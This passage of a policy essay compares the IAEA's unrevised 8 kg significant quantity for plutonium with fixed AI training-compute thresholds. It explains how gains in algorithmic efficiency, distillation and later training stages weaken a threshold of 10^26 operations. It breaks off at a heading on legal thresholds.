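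Governments with an interest in reprocessing worked to improve the inspection of large plants. Japan proposed and paid for a four-year study of the problem with France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, the IAEA and the European inspectorate. The study produced guidelines in May 1992. There is no sign that the participants discussed the SQ, but lowering it would have made their task harder just as they finished.

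The difficulty is real at large reprocessing plants, but it does not arise at stores or reactors, so it is a weak reason for keeping 8 kg everywhere. For the large plants, the IAEA could have lowered the SQ and restored an allowance like the looser accountancy goal it used until about 1990. Making the gap between the goal and the allowance public would have been embarrassing, but it would have described the situation accurately.

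### The reprocessing industry

The industry objected openly. Marilyn Meigs, an executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that the "hidden agenda" of Cochran and Paine's proposal was "to shut down the reprocessing industry". She said companies would have to refit their plants, trucks, planes and trains with instruments that could measure smaller quantities, at a cost nobody would pay.

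She was partly right about their motives. Cochran said in the same article that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, and that as long as the trade continued, safeguards should rest on "hard facts, not myths". His wish to end the trade does not make his estimates wrong.

Lower values would also have burdened operators. At a plant that reprocesses 100 tonnes a year, the extra inventories needed for a 4 kg goal would stop production for about three more weeks a year. The argument about trucks and planes is less convincing, because the SQ is a goal for inspectors, and the rules on guarding shipments already treated 2 kg of plutonium as seriously as any larger amount.

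British Nuclear Fuels had little to lose directly. Most of THORP, its large plant in England, was outside IAEA safeguards because the United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state. The company was presumably concerned about the plutonium business as a whole, in which Japan, Russia and several European countries had recently invested heavily.

Meigs also argued that no one had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site, and that the priority should be to make "renegade" nations accept the existing standards. But Iraq had reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in violation of safeguards, and Romania had admitted producing small amounts without telling the IAEA. The lack of detected diversions is also weak evidence if inspectors could easily have missed one.

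The nuclear industry's influence is uncertain. The experts who spoke to the *New York Times* about disinformation also thought that a wish to let the industry grow had kept international controls loose. That is plausible for the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States was promoting nuclear power abroad. But no available document shows a company, or a government acting for one, blocking a change to the SQ.

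### States that dislike inspections

The IAEA's inspectors are overseen mostly by governments that are themselves inspected. The Board has 35 members, including most of the countries with nuclear industries, and needs a two-thirds majority to decide on a budget. The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, described a "continuing reluctance" among Board members, including those strongly committed to non-proliferation, to accept new measures that would burden them. Henry Sokolski told Al Jazeera in 2021 that a lower SQ would meet resistance from "more than a few states" that already resent existing inspections. Cochran wrote in 2005 that such resistance, together with limited resources, kept inspections less frequent than the IAEA's own goals required.

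The burden of a lower SQ would have fallen mainly on countries that few people suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. The IAEA assigns its inspectors mainly according to the amount of nuclear material, so in the 1990s Japan, Germany and Canada received much of their attention. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a lower SQ to add work mainly in the states with the largest nuclear programmes. These states could fairly ask what the extra inspections would achieve, and several of them also paid a large part of the IAEA's budget.

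However, some reforms passed despite the dislike of inspections. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. Both are more intrusive than a lower SQ, which would mean testing extra cans in a store that inspectors already visit. The Board accepted them because Iraq had shown why they were necessary. But nobody had caught a state building a bomb from 5 kg of diverted plutonium, so the case for a lower SQ rested on calculations.

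### Agreements that use the old figure

Another difficulty, Sokolski said, was that governments had negotiated inspection arrangements, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, around the existing SQs. He argued that the deal was "designed and sold" on the promise that Iran could not divert a weapon's worth of material in less than a year.

That promise depends on how much material a weapon needs. Suppose negotiators counted one SQ, 25 kg of uranium-235, as a weapon's worth, and Iran would have needed exactly a year to produce it. At the same rate, half as much would have taken six months, and the 3 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed would have taken about six weeks. This calculation ignores the time needed to prepare the enrichment plant, but it shows why a government that had defended the deal would not welcome a lower SQ.

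The same applies to any count in SQs. The uranium enriched to 60% that Iran held in June 2025 amounted to about 10.6 SQs. If the IAEA halved the SQ for HEU, the count would rise to 21, and with an SQ of 3 kg it would be 88. The uranium would be no more dangerous, but newspapers would probably report that Iran had enough for 88 bombs.

This reason is a weak explanation for the past. The values had already gone unrevised for 38 years when Iran signed the deal, and the United States withdrew from it three years later. Ordinary safeguards agreements do not contain the SQ.

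One fixed amount in the safeguards agreements would conflict with the most radical proposal, to cut the SQ for plutonium to 1 kg. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and HEU in total from safeguards, with the HEU counted by its uranium-235 content. If the SQ fell to 1 kg, a state could legally keep a whole SQ outside safeguards. The IAEA would have to renegotiate the exemption or accept the contradiction. A cut to 4 kg would not create this problem.

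### Which reasons the record supports

The values have now stood for 49 years, and most of the reasons cover only part of that time or only some of the places where the IAEA uses them:

| Reason | Does it defend 8 kg as correct? | Where or when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A first-time builder needs more plutonium | Yes | Throughout, but less convincing as knowledge spread |
| Weapon quantities are secret | No, it only makes a better figure hard to establish | For plutonium, until February 1994 |
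| Inspections would cost more | No | Throughout |
| The safeguards budget could not grow | No | 1985 to 2003 |
| Large plants could not meet the goal | No | Bulk-handling plants only |
| Industry would face higher costs | No | Mainly plants that handle plutonium |
| States dislike inspections | No | Throughout |
| The Iran deal relied on the old figure | No | From 2015 |

The argument about first-time builders is the only one that the number itself is right, and the evidence for it is thin. Pellaud mentioned technical factors without explaining them, and no published IAEA calculation shows that a newcomer needs 8 kg. The best-supported explanation is cost, together with member states' unwillingness to pay. Kyd gave that reason for the IAEA, and the Office of Technology Assessment gave it for the United States. The three disagree about whether the IAEA should change the SQ, but Sokolski, who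 wants lower values, also expects the expense to be an obstacle.

Cost can be a good reason not to lower the SQ, as well as an excuse. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a lower SQ would be the best use of extra money, even if the IAEA received it. Iraq had built its weapons programme at sites that inspectors never saw, and India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had also produced their weapons material outside safeguards. An inspector who spent another day testing cans in Japan had one less day to look for secret plants elsewhere. This is a good argument for spending the money differently, but the IAEA could have done so without continuing to describe 8 kg as the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. It could have published a lower figure and openly accepted that it would often miss the goal.

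## What the IAEA changed instead

After Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA focused on finding undeclared plants. It could do this without changing the SQ, and a smaller SQ would not have helped.

The IAEA already had a duty to look for such plants but few means of doing so, because inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement take place mainly at declared facilities. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), a working paper by the European Union and 47 governments, including Iraq's, describes this as the gap that later reforms had to fill.

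Programme 93+2, which also re-examined the plutonium SQ, divided its proposals into two groups by legal authority. The IAEA could carry out the first group under existing agreements and began to do so in 1995 (Mayhew, *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, 2022). The second group needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol. Lowering the SQ would have belonged in the first group, because no safeguards agreement contains the figure.

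### Environmental sampling

The first group of measures included more routine use of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a plant with cloths. Laboratories then search the dust for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes. Work with nuclear material tends to leave such particles behind, even in a clean plant.

Suppose an operator declares that its plant enriches uranium to 5%. A particle enriched to 60% would mean that the declaration was wrong or that the particle had come from somewhere else, perhaps on second-hand equipment. The IAEA would have reason to ask which, even if the plant's accounts balanced exactly. Inspectors who checked only the accounts would miss the discrepancy if the material had never been recorded.

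But inspectors can learn little about quantity from a particle, because the same dust could come from an experiment with a few grams or from the production of a full SQ. Sampling also does little to reveal that a state has removed cans of plutonium oxide from a store, because inspectors expect to find traces of plutonium there. It works best for detecting secret production and the misuse of enrichment plants, whereas the SQ was designed for the removal of declared material.

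### The Additional Protocol

The Board set up a committee in June 1996 to negotiate the Additional Protocol and approved the model text eleven months later. A state that accepts the protocol has to tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry, including its research on the fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, its exports of specialised equipment, and 15 kinds of activity, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells (shielded rooms). Inspectors can also ask for "complementary access" to places the state has not declared.

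Richard Hooper, then an IAEA director, told the committee that the list of activities was meant to cover every known process for obtaining nuclear material, along with the signs that such a process exists. Beryllium is a weak sign because, although it can be used in a reactor, it has substitutes. Tritium, a component of sophisticated weapons, is a stronger one because it shows that there is nuclear material somewhere. The committee nevertheless left the production of both off the list.

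*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes how analysts match one state's declared exports against another's imports and compare both with public trade data. If a shipment is missing from a declaration, the IAEA can write to the state for an explanation and, if necessary, ask for access. A supplier's report can also reveal a purchase by a country that has no Additional Protocol. Analysts have occasionally used trade records to work out when an activity started or stopped, and some of these timelines contradicted what the IAEA had heard from other sources.

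None of this depends on how many kilograms a bomb requires. A rotor tube contains no uranium when it leaves the factory, so nuclear material accounting would not cover it.

If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 2024, the IAEA reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. The number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

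### Planning for a whole state

Under the state-level concept, the IAEA plans its work for a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the current procedure:

1. Staff identify the routes by which the state could obtain weapons material. It might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or combine these.
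2. They estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
3. They set higher detection goals for short routes and for those that involve sensitive material or processes.
4. They choose the inspections and office work needed to meet those goals, and how often to do each.

The IAEA can therefore treat two countries with identical stores of plutonium differently if only one of them could quickly turn the material into a weapon. In the 1970s Japan wanted assurance that inspectors would treat it exactly like every other country. The IAEA now says it can "differentiate between States without discrimination" because it applies the same method to each.

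The calculation still uses the SQ. To estimate how long a route would take, staff use a model of a secret plant with standard times for processing one SQ. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define these times. A smaller SQ would shorten the processing time and could move a route into a more urgent class. This would probably happen rarely, since each class spans years and a state would usually need longer to build a plant than to process a few kilograms in it.

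The new procedure also avoided the main obstacle to lowering the SQ, which was cost. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied it to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The agency says this is consistent with the need to stay within its existing resources. However, all 45 already had an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. The IAEA was still adapting the procedure for states without them, about which it knows less.

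The IAEA still does traditional inspection work. In 2025 it checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

### The IAEA's reply to its critics

In 2021, after a study under a US State Department contract (Lisowski, *Grim Prospect*, 2021), the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center called for lower SQs. The IAEA responded that its other, newer measures allow it to detect diversions of less than one SQ, Al Jazeera reported.

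This is true for some diversions. A state that took 4 kg of plutonium from a store would still have to convert and machine it somewhere, and the IAEA now has better ways to find that place. But the reply is not an argument for 8 kg as the right amount, and it includes no probability of detection. That probability matters most at a large reprocessing plant, where the annual material balance can barely reveal the loss of a full SQ.

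The IAEA does not have these powers everywhere. In June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) notes that a couple of the countries outside the Protocol have substantial nuclear fuel industries.

In the IAEA's report for 2015, tables reproduced by FDD show that 11 of the 16 enrichment plants in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements were in states without an Additional Protocol. All nine reprocessing plants were in states that had one. The tables do not give the size of the plants, and some may have been very small. Still, the IAEA's reply was stronger for plutonium than for enriched uranium.

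Iran signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In February 2021, the year of the IAEA's reply, Iran limited inspectors to the access its basic agreement requires, according to The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*. Since the bombing in 2025, Iran has not allowed even all of that access, and the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several Iranian plants.

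Saudi Arabia may become another test. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026 that does not require an Additional Protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said his inspectors would have powers "very, very similar" to those in a protocol for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. That would help them catch a diversion from a known plant, but it would not replace the Additional Protocol's main addition, which was access to undeclared sites.

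### What the annual report stopped showing

The IAEA no longer publishes how often inspections meet their goals, which makes its reply harder for outsiders to judge. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, made this complaint in the 2017 FDD paper, arguing that the annual implementation report had come to cover output and spending instead of performance.

The report for 2015 shows what he meant. Inspectors carried out 249 inspections and spent 1,707 person-days at the 11 enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol, but the report leaves out the results. The report for 2010 still included some results. In the states where the IAEA had gone furthest with its newer approach, it met its objectives at 93% of the power reactors it evaluated but at only 74% of the plants that convert uranium or make fuel.

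Heinonen accepted that part of the change followed from the move away from fixed criteria for each type of plant. But he wrote that the IAEA's guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for plants and states, so the results presumably exist. Confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving them out, because the report for 2000 analysed each failure without naming the plant or the country.

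According to the IAEA's description of its state-level procedure, two similar plants may now have different targets, so a single percentage for all plants of one type would mean less than it did in 2000. That is a reason to publish different figures. The agency sets performance targets for every state and could report how many it meets, but its description of the procedure explains only how staff choose the targets.

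The change has also removed one obstacle to a lower SQ, since the IAEA no longer publishes percentages that a lower value would reduce.

### Other rules, revised and unrevised

Governments have changed some of the nuclear regime's other technical rules since the 1970s. One is the small quantities protocol, which is unrelated to the SQ despite its name. It suspends most safeguards procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. Under the original text, such a country did not have to send the IAEA an initial report on its material, and the IAEA could not inspect. The Board adopted a stricter text in September 2005, but each country had to agree to it separately. By June 2025, 86 countries had the new text in operation and 13 still had the old one. In 2024 the IAEA stopped drawing any safeguards conclusion for countries still using the old text.

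Exporting countries revise their rules more often. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group each keep a "trigger list" of equipment that a country may sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards. Goodman and Stern count 14 revisions of each group's rules. The suppliers added a second list after Iraq, for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and had revised it 11 times by 2022. Some changes responded directly to technology. In 2007, for example, the suppliers added special valves for enrichment plants.

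The Additional Protocol has two lists of its own. Annex I lists the 15 activities that a state must declare, and Annex II lists the equipment whose export it must report. The negotiators expected both to need updating, so they provided a simple way to amend them. The Board can amend either annex on the advice of an expert working group open to all member states, and the change takes effect in every Additional Protocol four months later.

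By May 2023 nobody had used this route. Goodman and Stern add that no government had made a formal proposal. The one serious discussion was in a committee that the Board set up in 2005. The Secretariat suggested reviewing the annexes, but after six meetings the committee had not agreed on any recommendation.

Parts of the annexes have since become outdated. Mayhew (2023) points out in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the entry on reactor coolant pumps still refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997. The section on reprocessing concentrates on the established chemical method and omits electrorefiners, which some newer methods use. Other entries may no longer be worth the paperwork, such as the one for nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain.

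Annex II began much as the SQ did. The negotiators copied it from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's mid-1990s list to avoid drafting a new one, and spent little time on it. Hooper said he could not imagine a list that more experts had discussed in greater detail. The suppliers have kept revising their list, but Annex II has not changed.

| Provision | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
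| Exporters' control lists | The exporting governments | 11 to 14 revisions each by 2022 |
| Small quantities protocol | The Board, then each state | Stricter text in 2005, which 13 states had not accepted by June 2025 |
| Annexes to the Additional Protocol | The Board, for all states at once | No amendment by May 2023 |
| Timeliness goal for unirradiated plutonium and HEU | Probably the Secretariat | Two to three weeks in 1983, now one month |
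| SQ for plutonium | Probably the Secretariat | 8 kg since 1977 |

Legal difficulty does not explain this pattern. The IAEA revised the small quantities protocol even though this required the consent of dozens of countries, but it has not revised the annexes, which would take one Board decision. The Additional Protocol was harder to introduce than any of these revisions, because every country has to bring its own into force. Only 66 states had done so by May 2005, eight years after the Board approved the model.

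Who carries the burden explains more. Exporters write rules for their own companies, and the buyers have no vote. The stricter small quantities protocol affected countries with hardly any nuclear industry, so it added no work for Japan and Germany. The longer timeliness goal reduced the work for everyone. A lower SQ would increase it, mainly in countries with large nuclear industries.

This explanation fits the annexes less well. Many of the countries that would have to report additional exports already control the same goods under the suppliers' list, and Sevini and colleagues consider updating Annex II to match that list relatively easy. They suggest that some governments fear having to change their domestic law. They also report that the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first.

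A second difference is that the exporters' groups meet to maintain their lists, so they revise them routinely. Nobody has a similar duty to reopen the annexes. SAGSI is supposed to keep the SQ valid, but it can only advise. A public failure can prompt change without such a routine, as the one in Iraq did for the Additional Protocol and the suppliers' second list, but no such failure has drawn attention to the SQ.

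Mayhew warns that the amendment clause could go unused for so long that any attempt to use it would look political. After 49 years, revising the SQ would probably look political too. To avoid this with the annexes, Sevini and colleagues propose that the Secretariat start with informal talks among a few countries that have the relevant technology and involve the Board only near the end. For the SQ, those countries would be the nuclear-weapon states, which did not respond when Blix asked them about it in 1990.

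## How a fixed compute threshold loosens as algorithms improve

AI developers keep improving algorithmic efficiency by designing better networks, choosing better data and changing how they train. These improvements reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A fixed compute threshold therefore loosens each year, allowing more capable models to stay below it.

### Effective compute

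Effective compute puts a number on this change. Let C be the training compute of a model, g the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves in a year, and t the number of years since lawmakers set the threshold. Then:

effective compute = C × g^t

This is the number of operations a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the algorithms of the starting year. Suppose that the original threshold was T operations and that lawmakers want it to keep marking the same level of capability. They need the value of C for which C × g^t = T, so the threshold has to fall to:

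C = T / g^t

Take T = 10^26, the figure in California's and New York's AI laws, and g = 6, a recent central estimate:

- After one year, the equivalent threshold is 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.
- After two years, it is 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24.
- After three years, it is 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year (g = 6) and the lawmakers leave the threshold at 10^26, then after two years a developer can stay just under it and still train a model with an effective compute of 3.6 × 10^27. That is 36 times what the lawmakers meant to allow. Cochran and Paine thought the SQ for plutonium was eight times too high. At g = 6, a compute threshold becomes eight times too high in about 14 months.

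### Estimating the yearly gain

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually estimate it as a residual, the growth in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their method has four steps:

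1. They put models on a single scale of capability. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a few years, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 overlapping benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.
2. They estimated how much capability compute buys on its own. Models in one family share the same training method and differ mainly in size, so the researchers could fit the line capability = k × ln(compute) + b. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168.
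3. They calculated b for the leading models of each period. It represents the quality of the algorithms, and it rose by 0.297 a year.
4. They converted this rise into compute. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only three families of four models each. The first Llama family implies a yearly gain of 5×, the second 4× and the third 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1× to 50×. The threshold would not loosen at 1×, while at 50× the equivalent of 10^26 after two years would be 4 × 10^22. When they looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9×.

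They also estimated that, with training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would raise a model's capability score by about 0.3 points a year. The leading models improved by 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer that always trained exactly at the threshold would therefore improve about half as fast as the leaders.

Earlier estimates were lower. A 2024 Epoch AI study of language models found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.83× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as about 22,000×, which averages about 2.5× a year, slightly below the 2.83× rate. A later critic argued that the total could be ten times too high because compute and efficiency tend to rise together,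 which makes their effects hard to separate. Reducing the total tenfold would still leave an average gain of about 2× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues arrived at 2.1× by a different route, through experiments. The table shows what each central estimate implies for a threshold of 10^26:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Equivalent threshold after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
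| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.83× | 1.2 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 2.3 × 10^25 | 37 months |

At 2.1× a year, a threshold takes nearly five years to loosen as much as it would in two years at 6×. The difference matters a lot for how often a law should be revised, but even at the lowest of these estimates, a fixed threshold is badly out of date within a decade.

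### Larger gains at larger scales

The formula assumes that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues assumed the same because they did not have enough data to test it, but the assumption is probably wrong.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000× efficiency gain by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. When they added published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total was still below 100×.

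The missing gains seem to appear only in larger models. The team trained transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, which transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute levels of 2023, about 10^22 operations, gave a gain of 352× from the switch to transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a further 3.7×, and the remaining improvements contributed 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. At 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20×.

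This is a long extrapolation. The team's largest models had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), and a small error in the trend becomes a large one at scales several orders of magnitude greater. The experiments also left out everything developers have invented since 2023.

If the pattern holds, the divisor should be larger for larger training runs, whereas g^t is the same for all of them. Let f(T) be the factor by which today's algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an old model trained with T operations. The equivalent threshold is then T/f(T). A threshold of 10^26 operations would loosen faster than one of 10^23, and small experiments would understate how fast the larger one loosens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms bring no benefit to a developer without enough compute to exploit them.

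Small-scale experiments tend to give low estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12× gain and better models 3.7×, which multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. But Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, the opposite of the pattern for transformers. Nobody has published an experiment near 10^26 operations that would settle how the two effects combine.

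AI companies could estimate the gain at that scale from their own training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how they do it and illustrates the method with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the gain is about 3×. Part of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company tried the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 operations, it might find a gain of 2.5×. The lower figure is closer to what a regulator needs, which is how little compute now matches an old model. Davidson thinks rumoured gains of 10× a year are probably measured the first way.

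### Frontier models below 10^26

The most direct evidence that 10^26 no longer marks the frontier comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to an OpenAI proposal that AI companies limit their pace according to pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

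Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The models below that figure include some that advanced the frontier, and many used far fewer operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The count also covers the later stages of training, a clarification that *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, attributes to a social media post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

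"Most" allows for exceptions, and the strongest models may be among them. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the claim is compatible with higher figures for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model took about 10^27 operations. Anthropic says that outsiders have usually guessed too high, so that number should be treated with caution, but Anthropic's statement doesn't show that Mythos is below the threshold.

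Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. He also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit its own pace of research. This is a forecast, but Kaplan knows what the company's unreleased models can do and what they cost to train.

Anthropic's political interest does not obviously explain the disclosure. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 the company has called for a lower threshold of 10^25, which would presumably bring more of its own models under the law. At g = 6, a tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress, after which lawmakers would have to cut the threshold again.

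Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 OpenAI models for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This does not mean g is seven times larger, because a developer can also reduce the loss by using more compute. Scores on a broad index of capability have not accelerated as much, according to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis. Still, a law that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year would depend on a rate that could change within months.

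### What a count of training operations misses

A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, which can also make it more capable. Reasoning models use much more of this compute than conventional models because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations could match a conventional one trained with 10^26.

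Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the small model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one. If a company uses 10^27 operations to train a model it never releases and 10^25 to train a distilled version that it sells, the count for the product is 10^25. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so the figure of 6× a year does not include savings from distillation. The same problem arises when a developer uses one model to generate large amounts of training data for another.

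Training after the first stage, pretraining, can also change a model a great deal. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. A law can count later training if it defines training compute to cover every stage, but this is harder when a different developer does that training. If a company publishes a model's parameters, another developer can fine-tune it with a small fraction of the original compute, and a rule that counts only the second developer's operations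 would miss nearly all the compute used to train the model.

Specialised models may not need much compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train. That was about a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and a millionth of a 10^26 threshold. The paper warns that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. No plausible adjustment for algorithmic efficiency would bring such models above a threshold written for general-purpose ones.

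### Does the threshold still cover the leaders?

Pilz and colleagues also supply the best argument for leaving a threshold alone. They describe two effects of falling costs: an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where a developer with a given budget can train a better model than before. The largest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so by the time smaller companies match last year's best model, the leaders usually have a better one.

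Suppose some dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance. At first, no developer can reach that level. As efficiency improves, the largest developer reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. At each stage, the largest developer has the most capable model and is the first to encounter new abilities.

On this view, if the purpose of the law is to watch the developers who discover new dangers, a fixed threshold works as long as those developers train above it, even though 10^26 operations produce a better model each year. Cheaper hardware even helps, because more companies can afford to cross the threshold. The performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every two years, so a run of 10^26 operations costs about half as much after two years.

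The argument is stronger because leading developers have increased their spending faster than others. They also increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries secret, which slows the access effect for everyone else. If the gains are larger at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the leaders benefit more from each discovery as well.

The argument does not cover the developers who follow the leaders. With a constant budget of 10^24 operations per run, a developer could match an original 10^26 model after about 2.6 years at g = 6, or 4.4 years at Epoch AI's older rate, without ever coming near the threshold. Pilz and colleagues accept this and claim only that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks for a time. They want governments to use that time to prepare defences. The delay is most useful where a stronger model can protect people against a weaker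 one, as it may in cybersecurity. In biology, attackers may have the advantage regardless of who has the better model. The leaders' advantage also shrinks once further improvements stop making a difference to the task, and it disappears if someone steals or publishes a leading model.

The events of 2026 support one half of the argument and undermine the other. The leading developers did keep increasing their spending on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

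But Anthropic's typical training run did not grow as quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to exceed 10^25 operations. The compute used for notable models had been growing by about 4.1× a year. Growth at that rate for three and a half years would give a run of about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of this, and the company used the rest of its compute for other work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

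Pilz and colleagues had assumed a simpler chain, in which investment determines the training budget and the budget determines the model's performance. In 2026 a developer could outspend nearly everyone, put most of the money into finding better methods, and train its products in comparatively small runs. A threshold for individual runs would miss that developer's lead. A rule based on total compute would reflect it better.

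The threshold may still cover Anthropic. If a law places duties on the developer, not only the model, one run above 10^26 is enough to bring the developer under it, and Mythos may have been such a run. Kaplan's figures concern a single company, and its competitors may train larger models. But if he is right that a developer could soon stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26, whether the law applies to the most capable models will depend on how their developers choose to divide their compute.

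## How far the nuclear comparison holds

The US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have each adopted a compute threshold since 2023. None has changed its number, though the US government has abolished its threshold.

### What has happened to the legal thresholds

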